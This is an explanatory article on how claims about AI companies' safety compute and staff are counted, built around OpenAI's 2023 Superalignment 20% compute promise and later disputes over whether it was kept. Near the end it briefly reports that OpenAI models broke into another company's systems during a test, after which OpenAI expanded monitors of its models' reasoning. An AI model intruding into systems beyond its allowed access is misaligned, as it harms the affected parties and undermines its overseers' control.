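# Compute and headcount claims about AI safety work: how companies and their critics can both be telling the truth

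## What does a claim about safety compute or safety staff measure?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to make those models safe. Some do alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or build filters against misuse. Companies occasionally state how much computing power or how many staff they give to this work, and former employees occasionally say the real amount was far smaller. The best-known dispute is over OpenAI's promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) to give an alignment effort 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything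 close to that.

Statements like these contradict each other only if they measure the same thing, and often they do not.

### Compute and its uses

In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many small calculations at once. Nvidia, the largest maker, charges over $30,000 each for its advanced ones, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers usually need such chips to test an idea about how to train a model or how to inspect one for hidden flaws.

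GPUs are scarce even inside Nvidia, according to Fortune. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating them "pain and suffering". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told taekim that every team at OpenAI has people whose output depends directly on their compute, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets how much.

A developer's chips do roughly three kinds of work. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. The experiments that precede it include small trial runs, tests of new methods, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. The third kind, inference, is running the finished model to answer customers' requests. Experiments cost much more than final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate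 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The two smaller Chinese companies they examined, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs.

Safety research mostly falls under experiments, and it competes with every other use of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety has to come from one of the other two. Compute can also move from research to customers. When a new image generator drew more users than OpenAI could serve, the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, Brockman said in remarks quoted by Gizmodo.

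### How to count it

The basic unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. It measures the amount of work chips do, so 10,000 chips running all year supply 87.6 million GPU-hours.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so anyone who adds them up has to convert them to a common unit first. The research group Epoch AI uses the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66, so an hour on a GB200 counts as nearly four hours on a Trainium2. Growth rates also depend on the unit. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in gigawatts of electrical power (0.6 to 1.9), but Epoch AI's estimates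 in H100-equivalents rose about four and a half times, because the newer chips do more work per watt.

A raw count of GPU-hours can overstate a team's share of compute if the team has worse chips than the rest of the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation in which a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team says that most of the team's compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

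The conversion is rough because it uses only peak speed. The H800, a relative of the H100, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, and Denain and Wu assume that developers get less computation from it. They also point out that experiments lose more time than final runs to waiting, failed jobs and debugging. A safety team that mostly runs experiments may therefore get fewer calculations from the same number of GPU-hours, or the same amount of money, than the group training the next flagship model.

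### A share has five parts

"X% of our compute goes to safety" is a fraction, and it can be written like this:

*safety share = N (who, stage, period) ÷ D (stage, period)*

The percentage is N, the compute that counts as safety work, divided by D, the total it is compared with. It has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies N, D, whose work counts, the stage at which the compute is measured, and the date or period.

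The numerator depends on how safety is defined, and reasonable definitions differ a lot. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they use their compute, and would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately lean the same way. They want a definition that could slow AI development, and for that purpose it is worse to miss capabilities work than to count other work as capabilities work. A company that wanted to show its commitment to safety could defensibly count work that improves both as safety work. Dean and Larsen also separate research from the automatic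 monitors that check customers' requests for misuse. A company that added these monitors to its safety total would report a bigger number without having done any more research.

A speaker can choose all compute, R&D compute or something narrower as the denominator. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to developing models. The same safety spending is therefore about 1.7 times as large a percentage of Anthropic's R&D compute as of its total. The term "training compute" can mislead, because Epoch AI and others often use it for the final training run alone. "All compute" is also ambiguous, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding those chips could change its estimate of a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

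The date matters when safety compute is given as a share of the total, because the total grows so fast. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fixed block of compute equal to a tenth of the 2023 capacity would be about a hundredth of the 2025 capacity, even though it had not been cut.

The stage takes more explaining, since compute passes through several on its way from a contract to a researcher's results.

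- **Secured compute** is capacity that a company owns or has contracted for, whether or not the chips are in place. It can run far ahead of anything in operation: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than a hundred times what it reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.
- **Installed compute** is the part that is in a data centre and ready to run. The company need not own it. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.
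- **Allocated compute** is what an internal budget assigns to a team. OpenAI reassessed these budgets every quarter, according to Kahn, and researchers could ask for more in between. An allocation may be a fixed amount or only a place in the queue.
- **Used compute** is the chip-hours that a team's jobs consumed. It is normally less than the installed amount, because some chips are always idle: spares, machines under repair, new racks that nobody has switched on yet.

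The last part of such a claim is who it covers. All the safety work in a company normally uses more compute than its alignment team does.

The numerator and denominator of a safety share can refer to different stages or periods. OpenAI's 2023 promise, for example, took its total compute from a single date but spread the use of the safety compute over four years.

### One company, many percentages

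A hypothetical company has contracts for 200,000 H100-equivalents and has installed 100,000 of them. Its first-quarter budget assigns every installed chip to a team. On average, 90,000 are in use, with 40,000 serving customers and 50,000 running R&D. The alignment team is assigned 3,000 chips and uses 2,000, half of them on projects that also make the company's models more capable. Researchers on other teams use another 3,000 for safety work. In the second quarter, the company installs more chips and its average use rises to 160,000, but nothing changes for the alignment team.

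The table starts from the alignment team's share of all compute used in the first quarter and then changes one part at a time.

| Part changed | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 ÷ 90,000 | 2.2% |
| Numerator: leave out projects that also improve capabilities | 1,000 ÷ 90,000 | 1.1% |
| Denominator: R&D compute only | 2,000 ÷ 50,000 | 4.0% |
| Period: second quarter | 2,000 ÷ 160,000 | 1.3% |
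| Stage: allocated instead of used | 3,000 ÷ 100,000 | 3.0% |
| Who: every team's safety work | 5,000 ÷ 90,000 | 5.6% |

Changing two parts at once widens the range further. The company's press office could say that 10% of R&D compute goes to safety (5,000 ÷ 50,000). A member of the alignment team who counts only pure safety work in the second quarter could say 0.6% (1,000 ÷ 160,000). Both figures are correct, although the first is sixteen times the second.

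### Counting people

Compute alone is a poor guide to effort. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has cautioned that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly show how much safety work a company does. The need for compute varies, though, and OpenAI describes part of alignment research as dependent on frontier models and "significant compute". A large, busy group that reads, argues and runs small tests may need very few chips, which is one reason to ask about staff as well.

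A headcount needs the same care as a share of compute, starting with the unit, which can be people or full-time equivalents (the total of each person's fraction of a working week). If twelve people work on safety full time and sixteen spend half their week on it, that is 28 people but only 20 full-time equivalents, so a company that wants a large number will count people.

A headcount can also cover either the members of a team or everyone who performs a function, such as alignment research, whatever team they are on. Kahn reports that when OpenAI closed its alignment team in May 2024, it told the roughly 25 people remaining on the team that it was reassigning them within the company. The team's headcount went to zero, but the number of people at OpenAI still doing alignment research depended on what those 25 did next.

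A headcount can be the number of people on staff on a given date (a stock) or the number who joined or left over a period (a flow). Kahn also counts at least six safety researchers from other teams who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. That figure covers only departures, so the safety staff could have shrunk, held steady or grown, depending on how many people the company hired.

### Who makes these claims, and what they can see

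A company holds the contracts, the budgets and the records of which jobs ran on which chips, so in principle it can calculate any version of the fraction, and it chooses which version to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a figure that is more informative than most because it comes with a denominator (R&D compute) and a period (13 to 20 July). Anthropic has argued that compute is worth reporting because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). For now, though, outsiders mostly have to trust the company's arithmetic.

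Departing staff who led a team know its budget, what it asked for and what management refused, which is good evidence about the numerator. They may know much less about the denominator, the company's total. They also often describe whether their team had enough compute, rather than what share it received. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote on leaving that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". A team can struggle on 20% of a company's chips if its plans are ambitious, or be comfortable on 1% if they are modest.

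Readers also can't tell how close an anonymous source was to the work. Kahn's sources were "familiar with" the team's work, which could describe a member, a manager or a colleague on another team. They had reason to stay anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or company shares that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork.) Agreement among several such people makes it unlikely that the account was invented, but it is weaker evidence for a percentage if they all saw the same budget and none of them saw the company's total.

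Outside analysts such as Epoch AI can estimate a developer's total compute from its electricity use or cloud bills, but neither shows how much went to safety. The totals are also uncertain. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, the electricity method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000. A safety team with a known number of chips would therefore have a share about a third larger under the electricity estimate than under the spending estimate.

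## What exactly did OpenAI promise in July 2023?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They thought that superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than humans) could arrive before the end of the decade, and that existing alignment methods would not work on it. Those methods depend on people judging whether a model has behaved well, which people can't do reliably once the model understands far more than they do. OpenAI therefore set up the Superalignment team and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

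The plan needed a lot of compute. The team would first build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and OpenAI would then run that system on a vast scale to work out how to align its more capable successors. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike said that the team was betting it could turn compute into alignment, and that it could count on having the compute because of the 20% commitment.

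### Two versions of the promise

OpenAI's announcement states the promise twice, in different words. The subtitle introduces the new team and says OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Anyone who stops reading there will probably take "this effort" to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI says that over the next four years it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It then calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to deploying them.

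The announcement also uses the four years in two ways. In the subtitle they are the deadline for solving the problem, while in the body they are the period over which OpenAI will provide the compute.

Checking whether OpenAI kept this promise requires knowing which compute the 20% is a share of, what "secured" includes, how much was due in each year, and who was supposed to use it. The announcement answers some of these questions. Leike, one of its two authors, clarified a little more in interviews that summer, but those interviews are weaker evidence of what the company meant than the announcement itself.

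### A share of which compute?

The words "to date" refer to a fixed total, the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. If the company later bought ten times as much, the promise would stay the same size. Mowshowitz (2023) noted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that 20% of compute secured to date differs from 20% of "forward looking compute", because OpenAI's compute was bound to grow. He was still impressed, since the amount was far more than anyone had expected, and he thought OpenAI would probably have to commit more later.

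Filan asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20% as new compute came in. Leike said it depended on how things went. The team might need much less than the promised amount, or a lot more, in which case it would have to go back and ask. He expected a good plan to get more compute, but a team entitled to 20% of all compute would not need to ask. Neither the text nor Leike's account of it supports the idea that OpenAI promised 20% of its future compute.

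Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that a share of 2023 compute could end up small compared with what OpenAI would have later, and with what it spent on capabilities work. Leike replied that the promise should be compared with other investments in alignment, and that by that measure it was an increase of much more than three times. He also described it on Twitter as the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then. That could well be true even if the promised compute shrank to a percent or two of the company's total within a few years.

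### What "secured" includes

In both interviews, Leike defined secured compute as everything OpenAI could use then plus everything it had ordered. OpenAI gave no figure for either part in the announcement, so outsiders could not work out how much compute 20% was.

Counting chips on order makes the promise larger but slower to deliver. If a company has 100 chips running and 200 on order, 20% of its secured compute is 60 chips. It could hand over all 60 on the first day only by giving up most of its running chips. A team that received 20 chips at the start would have a fifth of the installed compute but only a third of what the company had promised.

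Cloud contracts often run for years, so the compute a company has "secured" may include some of what it will use in three years' time. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post was "pretty sure" the promise meant 20% of all the compute OpenAI would have over the next four years, unless the company ended up with more than it was then projecting. "Secured" could mean this only if OpenAI had already ordered most of the compute it would use until 2027, and it almost certainly had not. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and another with Amazon in February 2026, and its capacity has grown enormously since the July 2023 announcement.

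### How much, and when?

OpenAI gave a period of four years but no timetable. Its announcement can be read in two ways, partly because "compute" can mean either chips or the work that chips do. If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years, alignment research gets a fifth of 2023 capacity each year. If OpenAI instead spreads a fifth of one year's work evenly over four years, the research gets a twentieth of 2023 capacity each year.

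The team itself seems to have had no better information. One person familiar with its work told Kahn that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

Leaving most of the compute until the end fits the research plan. Leike told Filan that he wanted a good idea of the right techniques after two years and a mostly finished automated researcher after three. Only then would OpenAI have a reason to run that researcher on a huge scale. In mid-2023 the team still had to work out how to use its compute well, and Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. Low use in the first year would not have been surprising. But the early experiments also needed chips, and a team that cannot test its methods in the first two years will have little worth scaling up in the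 fourth.

Leike also told Filan that if OpenAI missed its four-year research goal, it would have to tell the public. In the announcement, OpenAI made no similar commitment to report how much compute it had provided, and it named no amount due before July 2027.

### The team or the problem?

When Wiblin suggested that the new team might have an extremely high amount of compute per person, Leike told him this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method and pass it to another team that was better at running things at scale, and that team might then use much of the compute.

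The team's size makes this plausible. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more than 100 within the four years. But Leike himself was less clear about this at the start of his interview with Filan, when he said that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

The promise covered only part of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current products had become a large project on other teams, involving probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. If OpenAI counted that project's compute towards the 20%, it would be interpreting its promise more broadly than its wording suggests.

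The boundary between superintelligence alignment and product development is still hard to draw in places. Leike expected some superalignment research to be commercially useful straight away, including "scalable oversight", which uses AI to help people check the work of other AI systems. He also planned to judge the team's progress partly by whether its methods helped align GPT-5, then a future model. If a product team used one of those methods to train GPT-5, OpenAI could reasonably have counted the compute in either category, and it published no rule for such cases.

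Together, the announcement and Leike's explanations describe a fixed amount of compute, equal to a fifth of what OpenAI had or had ordered in July 2023. It was for work on aligning superintelligence by any team, over four years, with no other timetable. This is the most defensible reading, but many people at the time thought OpenAI had promised more.

### How people read it in 2023

Some reports specified that the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had already secured. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* says OpenAI will give the initiative 20% of its "currently secured compute power". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* similarly describes 20% of "today's secured computing power" going to the goal of aligning superintelligence. Under a repost of OpenAI's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader welcomed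 "20% of current compute" as the clearest sign yet that a major AI company cared about the problem.

The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take this to mean a fifth of four years' worth of compute.

Others left out the date and said the compute would go to the team. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to its superalignment team. Even Wiblin, introducing the interview in which Leike explained the limits of the promise, told listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20%" of its computational resources to the project.

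These few examples cannot show what most readers believed, but they do show that people who followed AI safety closely could come away thinking that one team would get a fifth of the company's compute. OpenAI's subtitle made it easy to think the compute was all for the team, because it mentions the team and then "this effort" in the same sentence. The date was lost when people shortened the sentence. Leike shortened it too, to "20% of its compute to date", in a Twitter thread that Mowshowitz quotes. His version keeps the date but drops "secured", so it leaves out the chips on order.

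### What each reading is worth

To see how much the choice of reading matters, suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and triples it every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. One unit running for a year supplies one unit-year, so the company has 4,000 unit-years over the four years. For simplicity, the 2023 base is the first year's 100 units, with nothing on order.

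| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 base for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Most of that gap comes from the base, because a fifth of each year's capacity adds up to ten times as much as a fifth of the 2023 base each year. In the first year, both promises give 20 units, so even someone with full access to the company's records could not tell from the amount alone which one it was keeping. By the fourth year, a fifth of current capacity is 540 units, while a fifth of the 2023 base is still 20, or 0.7% of the company's capacity.

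With the back-loaded schedule, a researcher in the first year would see one unit out of 100 and might conclude that the company had broken its promise, while the company could say it was on track. Waiting also makes the promise much easier to keep. Providing 17 units in the first year would take 17% of the company's capacity and delay other projects, but in the fourth year it would take only about 0.6%.

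Counting purchase orders raises the totals. If the company also had 200 units on order in 2023, and they arrived at the start of the second year, the base would be 300 units, and a fifth of that is 60. Alignment research might then get 20 units in the first year and 60 in each of the next three, for a total of 200 unit-years, or 5% of all compute.

The same total can leave the alignment team with very different amounts of compute, depending on who uses it. Suppose the company provides 80 unit-years and other teams use three quarters of them to run the new methods at scale. The company has then devoted all the compute it promised to the problem under that reading, while the alignment team has used 20 unit-years, or 0.5% of the total.

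### Is tripling realistic?

OpenAI's spending on compute has grown at close to the rate in the example. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an estimate from November 2026 that this spending is tripling every year. Epoch AI also cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by Brockman that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Spending differs from capacity, however, because it covers a whole year, while capacity is measured on a single date, and because the price of compute changes. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that triples its budget would normally more than triple its computing power. Prices can also rise, as hourly GPU rental prices did by about 30% in early 2026 because compute was scarce.

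Capacity itself has grown at least as fast. In gigawatts, it roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in H100-equivalents over those two years at about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025.

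The result is sensitive to how fast capacity grows. If alignment research gets 20% of the 2023 base each year, its share of all compute is 2% when capacity triples annually, 0.9% when it quadruples, and 5.3% when it doubles.

A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 would be about 20,600 H100-equivalents based on Epoch AI's estimates, or around a thousand for each of the 20 people on the original team. The same amount would be about 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. The amount OpenAI pledged could be higher or lower, because these estimates are for December rather than July and leave out chips still on order.

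The four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute near the end of that period, it still has about seven months to do so as of December 2026. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, so that compute could only go to other teams working on the problem.

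## Did OpenAI break the promise?

Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and co-written the promise, made the first public complaint. On 17 May 2024, the week he left OpenAI, he accused the company in a series of posts on X of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. In a post that Kahn quotes, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, had sometimes struggled for compute, and was finding it harder and harder to do its research.

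Leike did not mention the 20% or say that OpenAI had broken a promise. He described a shortage, and a team can run short of compute whatever its share is. He also wrote only about recent months, so his messages don't show whether the team had enough in 2023. But The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, from August 2024, reported that Leike had claimed OpenAI had not kept its commitment. That claim came from anonymous sources who had spoken to Kahn.

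### What the insiders reported

Kahn published his report on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's messages. His half-dozen sources all said that the Superalignment team never had close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got far less than that in the regular quarterly budget, and when it asked for more, OpenAI's leaders usually refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

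Kahn describes the promise variously as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, 20% of its "then-available" resources, and 20% of the compute it had secured as of July 2023. The difference could matter, because a team with a fifth of the running chips might still have had much less than a fifth of everything OpenAI had secured. But it is unlikely to explain the apparent shortfall, since later reporting suggests the team had far less than a fifth even of the running chips.

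The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

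Both accounts can be right, since a shortage that existed from the beginning can still get worse, but they suggest different explanations. If the trouble started in November, OpenAI may have meant to keep the promise until the team lost its advocate. If the team was short from its first weeks, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise. Leike's "past few months" fits the majority's account slightly better, although he was describing when the work became hard, not when the budget fell short.

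OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and neither did McGrew or Murati. Altman and Greg Brockman did reply to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. The 20% was for research on those future models, so the reply was a sign that OpenAI's idea of safety work was moving away from the purpose of the promise.

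### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its public commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety".

OpenAI had never made that commitment. The senators cited the July 2023 announcement in a footnote, but they left out "secured to date" and the four-year period, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety research in general. They also made it easy to avoid giving a number, because they asked for one, the percentage of compute that went to safety research, only if OpenAI answered no. If it answered yes, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking.

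Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years, the broadcaster NDTV reported. He said the commitment was always meant to apply to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it.

Kwon had good grounds for one part of this, his denial that the compute belonged to one team. Leike, that team's leader, had said the same thing a year earlier.

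He had much weaker grounds for replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", because OpenAI had said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing safety work. If that older work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise partly by continuing what it was already doing.

Kwon also did not say that the Superalignment team had received 20%, which would have been the simplest answer to Kahn's report if it were true. He disputed what the promise meant but not the insiders' account of the team's budget, which makes that account more credible.

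### Altman's version

Altman posted his own summary on 1 August. He wrote that, "as we said last July", OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company.

It is unclear which computing resources he meant. His sentence is close to Kwon's without "we had secured", so he may have been shortening it and meant the 2023 total. But read literally, his sentence covers a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 340,000 H100-equivalents, over sixteen times as much as two years earlier.

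Altman's wording could therefore make the promise much larger, but it also lets OpenAI count far more work towards it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) describes a recent example. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI expanded the automatic monitors that read its most capable models' reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. The monitors use about 20% as much compute as the inference they watch over.

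This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 promise, but it would bring OpenAI much closer to meeting Altman's version of it. If OpenAI monitored all its inference, the monitors would use 20 chips for every 100 running the monitored models, or a sixth of the combined total. If it monitored half, they would use about 9% of the total. OpenAI has not said how much of its compute it monitors. Monitoring is plainly a safety effort, and some of it arguably also helps with superintelligence alignment, because people will need ways to supervise models smarter than they are. But most of the compute goes to running the monitors every day rather than to alignment research.

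X users can add context to a post by writing notes, which other users rate for helpfulness. In one note responding to Altman, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), users objected that the original promise was for 20% of compute secured to date, and that it was for the "superalignment effort" under Sutskever and Leike, not for safety across the company. They also said that the Superalignment team never received the promised compute.

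The note corrects Altman on the total and on the kind of work. But it refers first to the "effort" and then to the "team", repeating an ambiguity in the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement. The note is right that the team didn't get 20%, but its claim that OpenAI had promised the compute to the team is weaker.

### How the promise changed in a year

By August 2024, at least six versions of the promise were in circulation. All included the 20% figure, but no two were otherwise identical.

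| Version | 20% of what? | For what? | Whose work? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The new team and others | Over four years |
| Senators, July 2024 | Its computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Compute it had secured | AI safety | Whole company | Over several years |
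| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts | Whole company | Not stated |
| X users' note, August 2024 | Compute secured to date | Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike's effort | Not stated |
| NDTV, August 2024 | Its computing resources | Safety-related research | Not stated | Over several years |

That month, The Decoder described the promise as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures. This is almost the same as Altman's version, with "its" in place of "the". The outlet had reported the total correctly a year earlier.

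Leike, like the press and OpenAI's management, left out that the promised 20% was a share of the 2023 total. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his launch tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The senators pressing OpenAI made the same mistake, which helped the company because Kwon could answer "yes" to a question about a huge promise while describing a much smaller one.

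### The charge of "gaslighting"

A few days after Kwon's letter, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who followed AI companies' commitments closely, called it "straightforward gaslighting". He thought OpenAI was now denying that it had ever committed the compute to Superalignment. He conceded that he had found no completely explicit statement that the compute was for Superalignment, but he thought the subtitle was clear enough. As far as he knew, everyone had read it that way, including people at or close to OpenAI.

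What everyone believed is good evidence of the impression OpenAI gave and of what it could have corrected. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI committed to, particularly because the body of the announcement is more precise than the subtitle.

Stein-Perlman then corrected the body text to say that the compute was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, not for the Superalignment team. He still thought this excluded most of what Kwon wanted to include, such as near-term safety work and the training that turns a raw model into a product. He also noted that, read literally, the promise might not require OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027. But he held that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise by refusing the team compute without giving it a plan for when it would get any.

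His corrected charge is better than the original. A company that intends to provide most of the compute in the fourth year can reasonably turn down requests in the first, but it has no obvious reason to hide the schedule from the people planning the research. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. Without that information, a team can't tell whether to prepare for a large amount of compute later or make do with what it has.

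Stein-Perlman also asserted that when OpenAI denied the team compute, the reason was not that other safety work needed it. He offered no evidence for this. The gap is important because if other teams were using a lot of compute for superintelligence alignment, the team's small allocation would be weak evidence that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

Another problem with Kwon's letter is that only the words "had secured" limit the promise to 2023 compute. Stein-Perlman called the sentence close to the most misleading way of putting it, and he was right that it was misleading. NDTV's reporters had the letter and still told readers that the promise was for 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

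### What has come out since

The most specific evidence about the team's share appeared in April 2026, in the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. This agrees with Kahn's earlier report, though the two reports may have fewer than ten separate sources between them, since some people may have spoken to both.

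It also matters what total the number is a share of. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, that total was growing while the team existed. Even if OpenAI's capacity tripled in those ten months, 2% of the final amount would have been 6% of the compute it had at the start, and a smaller share of what it had secured, because that included chips on order. For most of the period the team would have had less. This rules out the team getting a fifth of the 2023 compute each year, or even a fifth of the chips then running, and probably rules out 5% a year. It fits a schedule that one of Kahn's sources had mentioned as a possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

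But there is no evidence that OpenAI ever had such a schedule, and the New Yorker reports a conversation that counts against it. When Leike complained about the team's compute, Murati, the chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That would be a strange thing to say about a promise to provide most of the compute in 2026 or 2027, because OpenAI was growing so fast that a fifth of its 2023 compute would by then be a very small part of the total. Her remark makes more sense if she and Leike both understood the promise as a claim on a large part of the chips OpenAI had at the time. If so, her understanding of the promise was much closer to the critics' than to what Kwon told the Senate.

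This is only one reported remark, without the rest of the conversation, and Murati may have meant that the team's specific request was unrealistic. Still, it is the best available evidence of how OpenAI's leaders saw the promise before it became a public dispute.

Leike, also quoted by name in the investigation, says that the promise "was a pretty effective retention tool". He suggests that it influenced researchers' decisions to stay, but does not say that OpenAI made it for that purpose. Mowshowitz goes further and calls the promise "massively broken". His verdict follows if OpenAI owed the compute to the team, as the New Yorker describes the pledge, but it is harder to support from the longer statement in the announcement.

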